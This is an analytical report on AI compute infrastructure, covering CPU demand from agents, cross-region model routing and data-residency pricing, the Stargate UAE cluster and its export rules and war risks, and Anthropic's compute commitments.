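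The chip designer Arm's estimate is harder to justify. According to TrendForce, Arm expects a gigawatt of data centre capacity to need 120 million CPU cores once agents are in wide use, up from 30 million. Arm's own new CPU has 136 cores and draws 300 watts, or about 2.2 watts per core. At that rate, 120 million cores would use 265 megawatts, more than a quarter of the site's power and five times Bajarin's best share. If a gigawatt site could serve 31 million agents, as the AA-AgentPerf scores suggest, each agent would have almost four cores.

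Most of these forecasts come from firms with something to sell. Arm began selling its own CPUs in March 2026. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026) argues that customers need whole new racks of CPU servers, which AMD supplies the chips for. Creative Strategies and TrendForce sell reports on the trend. TrendForce also cites an early version of Raj and colleagues' paper, which said agents can spend 90.6 per cent of their time on tools. The current version gives 88 per cent, and only for the most tool-heavy tasks.

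### Supply and demand for CPUs

Shipments of AI servers are forecast to grow faster than those of CPU servers. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (January 2026) predicts growth of more than 28 per cent for AI servers and 12.8 per cent for all servers, which implies that other servers will grow by less than 12.8 per cent. TrendForce did expect Google and Microsoft to buy more general-purpose servers for inference.

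Shipments can understate demand when parts are scarce. In April, TrendForce still expected total growth of about 13 per cent, but component delays were slowing the market and suppliers were prioritising AI servers, according to a summary on the trade news site I-Connect007.

Prices are better evidence that agents, among other uses, have made CPUs scarce. Intel and AMD raised prices on some models late in the first quarter of 2026, which TrendForce attributes to demand from both AI and ordinary data centre work. TrendForce also warns that Intel may not mass-produce its next two server CPUs until 2027, because too many chips from its newest manufacturing process are faulty. Other suppliers are entering the market. Nvidia now sells its Vera CPU separately from its accelerators, OpenAI and Meta are among the first customers for Arm's chip, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft design CPUs for their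 own data centres.

AMD's results show strong demand but not how much of it comes from agents. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 45 per cent to $13.38 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The data centre business brought in about $8.6 billion, or 64 per cent of the total, nearly double the year before, but that includes accelerators and complete racks as well as CPUs. AMD expects its server revenue to double in 2027 and says it has secured the supplies it needs. Intel also reported strong data centre growth, but its shares fell by more than 30 per cent, partly because investors doubted that it could meet demand.

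A CPU shortage could be expensive for an operator even though CPUs are a small part of its costs. At DeepSeek's density, an operator 40 servers short would have no sandboxes for 100,000 agents, leaving about 1,700 GB300s with no agents to serve.

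## Serving one model from many regions: Amazon Bedrock and the SkyWalker experiment

Accelerators also sit idle when their users are asleep. An operator with hardware in several regions can send work from a busy region to a quiet one. Amazon Bedrock has done this since August 2024. Bedrock is a service through which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and other developers. Xia and colleagues built a research system called SkyWalker, or SkyLB, and measured how much hardware this kind of routing can save.

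Operators serve a model from several regions to handle daily peaks, shorten delays, protect against outages, and get more hardware than they can in one place. Some must also obey laws or contracts about where data may go. Most of these reasons don't require hardware in any particular country.

### How Bedrock routes a request

A Bedrock customer sends each request to one region, the source region, and names an inference profile, which determines where Amazon may run the model. A geographic profile covers an area such as the United States or the European Union. In an example from AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 request sent to the Virginia region can run in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon. Stored data stays in Virginia, but the prompt and the answer may travel between the three regions over Amazon's own network.

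Amazon announced worldwide profiles in *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), a year after it introduced the geographic ones. By default, the service tries the source region first. If the request has to go elsewhere, the service chooses a region based on free capacity, delay and whether the model is available there, according to AWS. The customer pays the source region's price wherever the request runs.

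The list of regions in a geographic profile never changes after AWS creates the profile, so a company's lawyers need to approve it only once. A worldwide profile gains regions as AWS adds them. A company can block worldwide routing with a rule that forbids every region except those it names. A rule that forbids only certain named regions does not work, because Bedrock records the destination of these requests as "unspecified", as AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains.

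Microsoft's cloud, Azure, similarly lets customers choose worldwide processing, a "data zone" or a single region. Microsoft's definitions, quoted in Timewell's guide for Japanese customers, list three data zones: the United States, the EU and Asia Pacific. Even with the regional option, Microsoft can move requests between regions in the same geography for operational reasons. The regional option also has the smallest choice of models, according to Microsoft's *Enterprise trust in Azure OpenAI Service strengthened with Data Zones*.

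AWS and Microsoft both present routing largely as a way to get more capacity. AWS recommends it for unplanned bursts of traffic, and Microsoft gives US government customers higher default quotas in a data zone than in a single geography. When capacity is scarce, providers have a reason to use hardware wherever it is available, which may be far from the users.

### Pooling daily peaks

Suppose three regions each need 100 units of capacity at their peak and 50 at other times, and the peaks fall at different hours. If each region serves only its own users, the operator needs 100 units in each, or 300 in total. But total demand never exceeds 100 + 50 + 50 = 200, so a shared pool needs a third less hardware. If that pool is spread evenly, each region has about 67 units. The region at its peak sends a third of its requests to the other two, which have just enough room for them.

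If two of the regions peaked together, the pool would need 250 units. Regions in one geography often peak at nearly the same time. Virginia and Oregon, for example, are only three hours apart. Most of the saving therefore requires worldwide routing. Xia and colleagues criticised Bedrock in 2025 for keeping requests within one continent. Amazon lifted that limit for Claude Sonnet 4 later that year.

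### The SkyWalker experiment

Moving requests freely between machines would waste the KV cache. SkyWalker tries to use idle machines while sending most requests to the machines that already hold their cache.

It has a load balancer in each region, and each request goes to the nearest one. The balancer then works through these steps:

1. It checks which local machines have room. A machine counts as full if any request is waiting to join its batch.
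2. If a local machine has room, the request stays in the region. If several do, the balancer picks the one that has received the text most similar to the start of the prompt.
3. If all local machines are full, it considers regions that have a free machine and a short queue. It picks the one to which it has already sent the most similar text.
4. If no region has room, the request waits at the balancer.

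To judge similarity, each balancer records the prompts it has sent to each destination. Its record for a remote region omits prompts that other regions have sent there, but this has little effect because prompts from different regions shared only about 2.5 per cent of their opening text. A simpler version of SkyWalker assigns each user or session to a fixed machine and uses another only if that machine is full.

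Xia and colleagues used two public collections of real conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations with data on users' locations, and ChatBot Arena comes from a site where people compare models. In ChatBot Arena, two prompts from the same user shared 2.5 times as much opening text as prompts from different users, and in WildChat they shared 7.6 times as much. In a third workload, a model solved school mathematics problems by exploring a tree of partial solutions, whose branches share long prefixes.

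The experiment used up to 12 machines across the United States, Europe and Asia. Each ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on one Nvidia L4, a modest accelerator. Simulated users in all three regions replayed the conversations. The table shows the share of input that came from the cache for each system with published figures on conversations.

| System | How it picks a machine | Input from cache |
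|---|---|---|
| Round robin | Each machine in turn | 11–17% |
| GKE Gateway | Google's general-purpose balancing between clusters | 18–24% |
| Least load | The machine with the fewest unfinished requests | 28–31% |
| SkyWalker | The best cache match among machines with room | 37–47% |

The other two baselines were consistent hashing, which ties each user to one machine, and SGLang Router, part of a widely used serving program, which looks for cached prefixes. Both could overload a machine because they sent it requests without checking whether it had room.

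According to the paper's summary, SkyWalker's throughput (work completed per second) was 1.12 to 2.06 times that of the other systems, with the largest gains over GKE Gateway. But in the detailed results, least load reached 97 per cent of SkyWalker's throughput on conversations, which seems inconsistent with a minimum gain of 12 per cent. Consistent hashing was 2 per cent faster than SkyWalker when all the solution trees were the same size. When some users sent much larger trees, consistent hashing fell behind because it kept sending their requests to machines that were already busy.

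The gains in speed were larger. SkyWalker's typical wait for the first token was 16 to 58 per cent of that on other systems, and its median reply finished 1.05 to 2.14 times as fast. But every baseline except GKE Gateway had a single load balancer in the United States. With those baselines, European and Asian requests had to cross an ocean before the balancer could choose a machine, so part of SkyWalker's lead comes from having a balancer nearby.

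A test within one region removed that advantage. With four machines and 30 users, holding requests back until a machine had room raised throughput by 27 per cent and cut the 90th-percentile wait by a factor of 18. A fixed limit on requests per machine did worse, because one L4 could hold 20 to 50 requests, depending on their length.

To estimate the cost saving, Xia and colleagues simulated American working hours, with 120 users in the United States and 40 each in Europe and Asia. They compared SkyWalker with a system in which each region served only its own users. With the same number of machines, SkyWalker's throughput was 7 to 18 per cent higher. SkyWalker needed nine machines to match the throughput that the separate regions achieved with 12, a saving of 25 per cent.

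If each of the three regions peaked in turn at 120 users while the other two had 40 each, separate regions would need capacity for 360 users and a pool would need capacity for 200, or 44 per cent less. The measured saving was smaller, at 25 per cent, probably because the 12 separate machines were too few for the American peak. Four of them served 120 users, while each of the other two groups of four served 40. The experiment also tested only one moment in the daily cycle and compared total throughput, not each user's waiting time. It is good evidence that pooling saves hardware, but the 25 per cent applies to one pattern of demand and a model far smaller than frontier models.

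### When distance matters

SkyWalker keeps a request in its region whenever a local machine has room, even if a distant machine holds the cache. *GORGO* (Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh, 2026) instead bases routing on network delay, the computation needed for prefill and queueing time together.

At the prefill speed Ibrahim measured for GLM-5.3, a 150-millisecond network delay lasts as long as prefilling about 7,800 tokens. If both machines are free, a short question should stay local. The median call from the coding agents in TraceLab reused 119,000 cached tokens, which would take 2.3 seconds to prefill again, so it should go to the machine that holds its cache, even across an ocean.

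Another option is to send the cache to the request. With GLM-5.3, the cache for 119,000 tokens takes up 5.8 gigabytes, and sending it over a link of 10 gigabits per second would take 4.6 seconds, which is longer than recomputing it. With V4.1-Flash, whose cache entries are much smaller, the transfer would take less than a tenth of a second.

For an ordinary chat, distance adds a single delay of up to 200 milliseconds. That is 2 to 7 per cent of the 3 to 10 seconds that AA-AgentPerf allows for the first token. Distance matters more for uses that need a response in a fraction of a second, such as speech or code completion.

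Agents are different because the model and the sandbox exchange messages throughout the task. If they are in different regions with a round trip of 150 milliseconds, an agent that makes 100 tool calls one after another loses 15 seconds. That adds 1.25 per cent to a 20-minute task, but 25 per cent to a one-minute task. The average user request in TraceLab makes 10.8 tool calls, so it would take about 1.6 seconds, or 0.6 per cent, longer.

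This delay depends on the distance between the model and the sandbox, so an operator can avoid it by moving both to the same region, even one far from the user. On Anthropic's own platform, the two can be in different regions by default, because code execution takes place in the United States while the model may run anywhere unless the customer restricts it, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*.

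Delay alone is therefore rarely a reason to put hardware in the user's country. A data centre elsewhere on the same continent is usually close enough, and one on another continent is close enough for long agent tasks.

### Carbon and response-time limits

Some grids emit over ten times as much carbon per unit of electricity as others, so an operator could also use routing to cut emissions. *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of 16 data centres across northern Europe, the eastern United States, Asia and South America. Each had 32 Nvidia A100 accelerators. Simulated round trips between regions took 85 to 280 milliseconds, based on a year of measurements between Amazon's regions.

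The scheduler had to minimise emissions while meeting two limits. The first token had to arrive within 3 seconds, and later tokens had to average no more than 100 or 200 milliseconds each, depending on the model. The best scheduler assigned requests in groups and limited how many each data centre could take. It cut emissions by up to 60 per cent compared with sending requests to each data centre in turn, and on average 3 per cent of requests missed a limit.

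The benefit shrank as the system got busier. At low load, the best scheduler cut emissions by 54 to 60 per cent, and at most 1.3 per cent of requests missed a limit. At high load, it cut emissions by about a third, and up to 12.5 per cent of requests to the smaller models missed a limit. A simpler scheduler, which sent each request to the cleanest data centre that seemed fast enough, did much worse, with 45 per cent of requests to Mixtral 8x7B, the largest model tested, missing a limit at moderate load.

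Up-to-date information mattered more than distance. Each scheduler relied on periodic reports of how busy the data centres were. When the reports came at least every two seconds, no more than 8.2 per cent of requests missed a limit at moderate load. With five seconds between reports, the figure rose to between 10.5 and 32 per cent, because schedulers in different regions kept sending work to the same clean data centres before the next report showed that they were full.

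These savings depend on spare hardware. Under the best scheduler, copies of Llama 3.1 8B were idle 73 per cent of the time at low load and 33 per cent at high load. An operator that pools daily demand peaks across regions to buy fewer accelerators gives up much of the spare capacity it would need to move work to regions with cleaner electricity. The simulation also treats every request as independent. An agent's next call would lose its cache if the scheduler sent it to another region, so the savings would probably be smaller for agents.

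### Protection against outages

Failures can affect a whole region at once. In *HACO*, Li and Du (2026) mention damage to submarine cables in the Red Sea and overheating at an Azure site in western Europe. Serving a model from a second region protects against such failures, but only if that region has enough spare capacity for the extra requests.

In the example with three regions, a pool of 200 units has about 67 in each. If one region fails, about 133 are left to meet a demand of 200. To meet that demand after losing any one region, the operator would need 100 units in each, or 300 in total. Separate provision also takes 300, so full protection eliminates the saving from pooling. Spreading the pool across more regions reduces the total needed. With six regions of 40 units each, the operator could lose any one and still supply 200, for a total of 240. An operator can also reduce demand during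 an outage by pausing work that isn't urgent.

Routing for extra capacity does not guarantee protection against a regional failure either. Microsoft warns its US government customers that a failure in the primary region of a data-zone deployment affects all traffic that Azure first sent there. Customers need a separate plan for switching to another region.

HACO, a system that Li and Du built for agents, sends the same request to several copies of a model when one might fail. If each copy independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, two will both fail 1 per cent of the time, but the operator pays for both. HACO's calculation assumes that failures are independent, which would be too optimistic for two copies in the same region or connected through the same cable.

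### The price of keeping data in one place

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all charge about 10 per cent more to keep processing within a particular area. For Claude 4.6 and later models, Anthropic charges 1.1 times the standard rate to keep inference in the United States, including for cached tokens. According to Anthropic's price list, Claude Opus 4.8 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens when processed anywhere in the world, and $5.50 and $27.50 when processed only in the United States. Anthropic's own platform has no equivalent option for Europe or Asia, but AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists separate Bedrock profiles for the EU, Australia and India.

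OpenAI charges developers 10 per cent more for regional processing of models released since 5 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. This raises the price of GPT-6.2 Astra from $8 to $8.80 per million input tokens and from $40 to $44 per million output tokens. Business and education customers of ChatGPT can store their data in a chosen region at no extra cost, but the option excludes some products, including the coding agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*.

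AWS says worldwide routing on Bedrock costs about 10 per cent less than geographic routing. Directions on Microsoft (2024) found that Azure's data zones cost 10 per cent more than worldwide processing, and that reserved capacity in a single Azure region cost twice as much per hour as worldwide capacity.

For many open-weight models, Amazon sets a price for each region. The differences can be much larger than 10 per cent, as these prices for MiniMax M2.5 from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* show:

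| Region | Price per million output tokens | Compared with the US |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, Ohio, Oregon | $1.20 | – |
| Sydney | $1.24 | +3% |
| Frankfurt, Mumbai, São Paulo, Tokyo | $1.44 | +20% |
| London | $1.86 | +55% |

Prices need not follow costs closely. In the pooling example, separate provision takes 50 per cent more hardware, but the usual surcharge is only 10 per cent. One likely reason is that requests without restrictions can do most of the travelling. Suppose a certain share of each region's requests has to stay there. Each region then needs enough hardware for its own restricted requests at their peak, and the whole system still needs at least 200 units:

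*capacity needed = the larger of 200 and (300 × restricted share)*

Restrictions add nothing to the total until they cover more than two-thirds of requests. A rule that keeps European requests in Europe still lets idle European accelerators serve Americans. An operator can therefore keep some customers' data in place with little extra hardware, as long as most customers accept worldwide routing.

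Customers get a much larger discount for accepting delay. OpenAI takes 30 per cent off background requests to several of its models if the requests can wait up to two hours, and 40 per cent if they can wait up to eight. An operator can run such work after the local peak, without sending it abroad.

### Legal duties and customers' preferences

OpenAI describes data residency as a way to meet "internal policies or regulatory obligations". Both have the same effect on routing while they apply, but a customer can waive only its internal policies in return for a discount.

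European law often allows more than customers assume. EU rules, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restrict how organisations may move data out of the EU or process it elsewhere, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare* (2026). But the GDPR allows such transfers under certain conditions, for example if the EU has judged the destination's protections adequate or if the parties have signed a contract with approved safeguards. Rules for particular industries or for government work can be stricter.

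A contract can restrict an operator more than the law does. Microsoft promises its European business customers that their data will stay within its EU Data Boundary. In April 2026 it introduced an exception, called flex routing, for Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. When demand is high, Microsoft may run the model outside the boundary and store some pseudonymised data there. Flex routing is on by default for eligible customers that joined after 25 March 2026. Microsoft tells earlier customers to check their setting, and any customer can opt out.

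Flex routing suggests that Microsoft did not have enough accelerators in Europe for the busiest hours, or did not want to reserve them just for those hours. It also shows how an operator can loosen a contractual limit by asking customers for consent or making consent the default. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature could throw your GDPR compliance into* advises that customers who accept may need to assess the risks of processing data abroad and update their privacy policies.

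If the law or a customer forbids a transfer, the operator needs accelerators within the permitted area. It can pool hardware across all its EU sites if the rule covers the whole EU, but it may have only one site to use if the rule covers a single country. The operator can rent hardware instead of building a site, but it needs enough to handle the local peak in restricted requests and to hold at least one complete copy of the model, however few those requests are.

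## Building frontier capacity abroad: Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt computing cluster that G42, an Emirati AI company, is building near Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The project needs US government permission for its chips, and the site is within range of Iranian missiles and drones, which hit several Amazon data centres in the region in 2026. By that December, G42 had finished buildings for the first 200 megawatts but had not put them into service.

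### Progress by the end of 2026

Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled plans for a data center campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile, five-gigawatt campus that G42 would build and American companies would help operate. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus. It will cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

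Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the first two buildings were complete. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, they are now in commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and other systems. Telecompaper also reports that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, is preparing for the next phase. The partners had planned to bring this capacity online in 2026, which left only a few weeks for testing. The 300-megawatt figure in MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) includes a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman, another emirate.

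One gigawatt is more than half of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI uses all of the first 200 megawatts, they would be 3 to 4 per cent of the 5 to 6 gigawatts that forecasters expect it to have at the end of 2026.

The campus will draw on nuclear, solar and gas power. At full size, it could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If the campus's full five gigawatts equals a quarter of that demand, Stargate UAE alone would add about 5 per cent, and its first two buildings about 1 per cent.

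Cheap energy, fast construction and Emirati money are better reasons to build in the UAE than its location, which the Commerce Department also promotes. The department points out that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the country. Light in an optical fibre covers that distance and back in about 32 milliseconds, but chatbots and agents work well over much longer distances.

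### What the United States approved

Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department to send the best accelerators to the UAE, unless the recipients are on an approved list. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes how slowly the licences came. Shortly before the campus launch, Commerce withdrew a Biden-era rule that limited chip exports to many countries, but older rules still applied to the UAE. In November 2025, the department approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, on condition that both companies met strict security and reporting requirements. It reportedly also pressed the UAE to keep its promises to invest in the United States. By July 2026, only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42.

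Just Security reported that the 35,000 chips were enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, so the figure probably applies to each company. That would be about 2.9 kilowatts per chip, including CPUs, networks and cooling. At the same density, the first two buildings would need 70,000 chips and the whole of Stargate UAE 350,000. G42 had once asked for 100,000 chips a year, and at that rate filling the whole site would take three and a half years.

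By a rough estimate, the $30 billion budget could cover the hardware. At Bajarin's price of more than $4 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, 350,000 chips would cost at least $19 billion, leaving up to $11 billion for buildings, power and cooling.

Commerce changed the system on 10 July 2026. Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, but the text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), is narrower. It keeps the licence requirement and exempts a list of recipients:

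| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes | Commerce intends to review applications favourably |
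| Anyone else | Yes | May apply to join the list |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Separate American rules on prohibited uses and users still apply to all of them.

G42 and Core42 can apply to stay on the list after April 2027 if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule does not define that phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If G42's approval lapsed, OpenAI and Oracle could still bring in chips for their own use, so the cluster might keep growing.

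### Who controls the chips, the weights and access

The launch terms reserve the campus's computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, so an Emirati company would normally buy computing time or model access from one of them. The two governments also agreed to strengthen checks on who the customers are.

It is less clear who will own the chips. Under the July rule, OpenAI, Oracle, G42 and the Emirati government could each import them without a licence. The chips approved in November 2025 were for G42, but it is not publicly known how many of them, if any, will go into Stargate UAE, or who will own the rest of its hardware.

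It is also unclear who will hold the model weights. To serve its own models from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to store a complete copy of each model there. A thief could carry away a model the size of Kimi K2.6 on one disk. Just Security argues that weights will be harder to protect now that the US government has less oversight of the sites. It also warns that Chinese users could gain remote access to the chips, because the earlier limits on such access were conditions of export licences. Companies on the approved list no longer need those licences, but the customer checks in the launch agreement still apply.

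The UAE has made several concessions in return for its position. The Straits Times reports that it agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. DW cites a think-tank report that the UAE had already cut those ties in 2023, so at least part of the concession came before the campus. The UAE has also reaffirmed a promise to match its AI infrastructure with investment in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

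In return, the country gets a large data-centre industry and closer relations with OpenAI. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and state investors. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing investing in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

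### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. In early March, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and another damaged one in Bahrain when it landed nearby. AWS confirmed this, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the US military.

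AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that can take over from one another after a local fire or power cut. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers who had spread their systems across zones therefore lost their backup too, and Amazon's main computing, storage and database services failed. A region's zones are close enough together to copy data quickly, so one attack can hit several of them.

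AWS advised customers to restore their systems from remote backups and send their traffic to regions outside the Middle East. HostingAdvice's *AWS Warns Customers to Move Workloads After Drone Strikes* quotes AWS as telling them to "take action now". According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, AWS said in September that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. But AWS could not restore anything that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain.

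Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, attributes the losses to the drone strikes. Missiles probably also contributed in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the March attack impaired only one zone there, but that by September AWS was reporting damage to several, more than its services could withstand. The Nightly's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that Iran said in July it had hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain with missiles, and that satellite images showed damage to two of them.

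An AI operator hit in this way would still have copies of its model weights elsewhere, but it would lose any logs and users' files stored only in that region, perhaps to satisfy a data-residency rule. To keep serving users, it would also need spare accelerators in another region.

### How the war changed the plans

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

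Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with extra protection against air attack, but the rest of the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how far the revision had gone or what it would cost.

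Official reassurances deserve some caution because DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence suggesting Emirati authorities had repeatedly played down the effects of drone strikes. But Just Security notes that satellite images show construction continuing at the campus, which supports G42's account of the first phase.

Spreading capacity across several sites limits how much one attack can destroy. If five gigawatts were split equally among five sites, losing one would leave four gigawatts. Separate sites work better for serving models than for a large training run, whose chips must exchange data constantly. Each site would also need its own grid connection, backup power and air defences.

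The war makes building in the Gulf more expensive. According to a model by two Just Security writers, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months on average before the war, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. They calculated that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States if the war caused a six-month delay, raised construction costs other than computing equipment by 10 per cent, and required war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment per year. For a $30 billion project, the insurance alone would cost $150 million a year.

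Investors have not abandoned the region. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that Iran failed to frighten them off, and puts planned capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8 to 10 gigawatts. AWS is replacing its damaged equipment. Amazon plans up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and Microsoft confirmed that its new Saudi cloud region would open in November 2026. But these plans are small compared with the UAE campus, and announcements are weaker evidence than working data centres. Analysts in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) expected businesses to store data in more places, with Europe likely to benefit.

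### Where the money goes

The Middle East accounts for very little of the world's spending on AI hardware. The table combines IDC's first-quarter figures with those for the previous quarter, which come from *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026).

| Region | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $69.2 billion (77.0%) | $67.9 billion (75.7%) |
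| China | $8.4 billion (9.4%) | $7.8 billion (8.7%) |
| Middle East and Africa | $1.8 billion (2.0%) | $1.1 billion (1.2%) |
| World | $89.9 billion | $89.7 billion |

Spending in the Middle East and Africa was 535 per cent higher than a year earlier in the last quarter of 2025 and 233 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026. Those rates are high because the region had spent only about $300 million in each of the same quarters a year before. Spending fell by almost 40 per cent from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The war began during the first quarter of 2026, but IDC points to an unusually large number of deals in the quarter before. A few government-backed projects make up most of the region's growth, so one contract can change the total considerably. At the rate of the first quarter of 2026, the region would need more than four years to spend the $19 billion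 that Stargate UAE's chips might cost.

Spending by region does not show who owns or controls the equipment. In a 2025 Oxford study of which countries host AI computing, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu treat the location of data centres, the nationality of their owners and the nationality of the chip suppliers as separate levels of sovereignty. Stargate UAE is on Emirati territory and has an Emirati builder, but its main users and chip supplier are American.

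### Secure access or dependence?

The US government can refuse to allow more chips into a country that hosts a cluster, but it cannot easily take back those already installed. The UAE also controls the land and electricity, so American companies with billions of dollars of equipment there have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. A Just Security article predicts that the new export rule will give the UAE more influence over American AI policy.

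People in the UAE can use OpenAI's models from data centres elsewhere. Hosting the models locally protects their access if a cable breaks or capacity abroad runs short, but OpenAI could still withdraw its weights, either by choice or because the US government forced it to.

The UAE also depends on continued access to new chips, because accelerators improve so quickly that a country without them would soon fall behind. Washington could change the July rule as quickly as it introduced it. A Just Security article argues that the rule is vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington because the United States asked for so little in return. The article also suggests that the Trump family's financial ties to Sheikh Tahnoun may have helped the UAE get the rule, but gives no direct evidence. Before the 2025 chip approvals, Tahnoun bought a stake of about $500 million in a cryptocurrency venture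 founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff.

The cluster also needs skilled staff. By one estimate, only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 per cent in the United States. If foreign engineers left during a war or a political dispute, the UAE might struggle to run the cluster without its partners.

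Whether hosting secures access therefore depends on who owns and administers the chips, whether a contract reserves capacity for local users during a shortage, and whether the host has its own models and staff. Ellison described how much the cluster could serve, not a right to use it. Because access is reserved for American companies and approved providers, Stargate UAE seems to give the country more influence than independence.

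Chips that G42 or the government owns would offer more protection, because they could run open-weight models without OpenAI's consent. If the 35,000 chips approved for G42 were all GB300s, they could serve about two million coding agents at once on a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judging by the AA-AgentPerf results. The UAE would still need to find enough engineers to run the chips, and its break with China could limit which open-weight models it uses.

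## Anthropic's contracts for compute

Anthropic has no cloud business and rents nearly all of its hardware. In October 2026, it published a prospectus for a Nasdaq listing. The amendment of 10 November puts its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the quarter before the amendment.

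### Revenue per dollar of compute

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute and infrastructure, its largest operating expense (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). That is $2.06 of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 47 per cent but compute costs rose by 77 per cent (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), so the ratio fell to 1.72.

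The 2025 figure below comes from Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The first-quarter figures are its half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | 160% of revenue | 0.63 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 1.43 |
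| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.06 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

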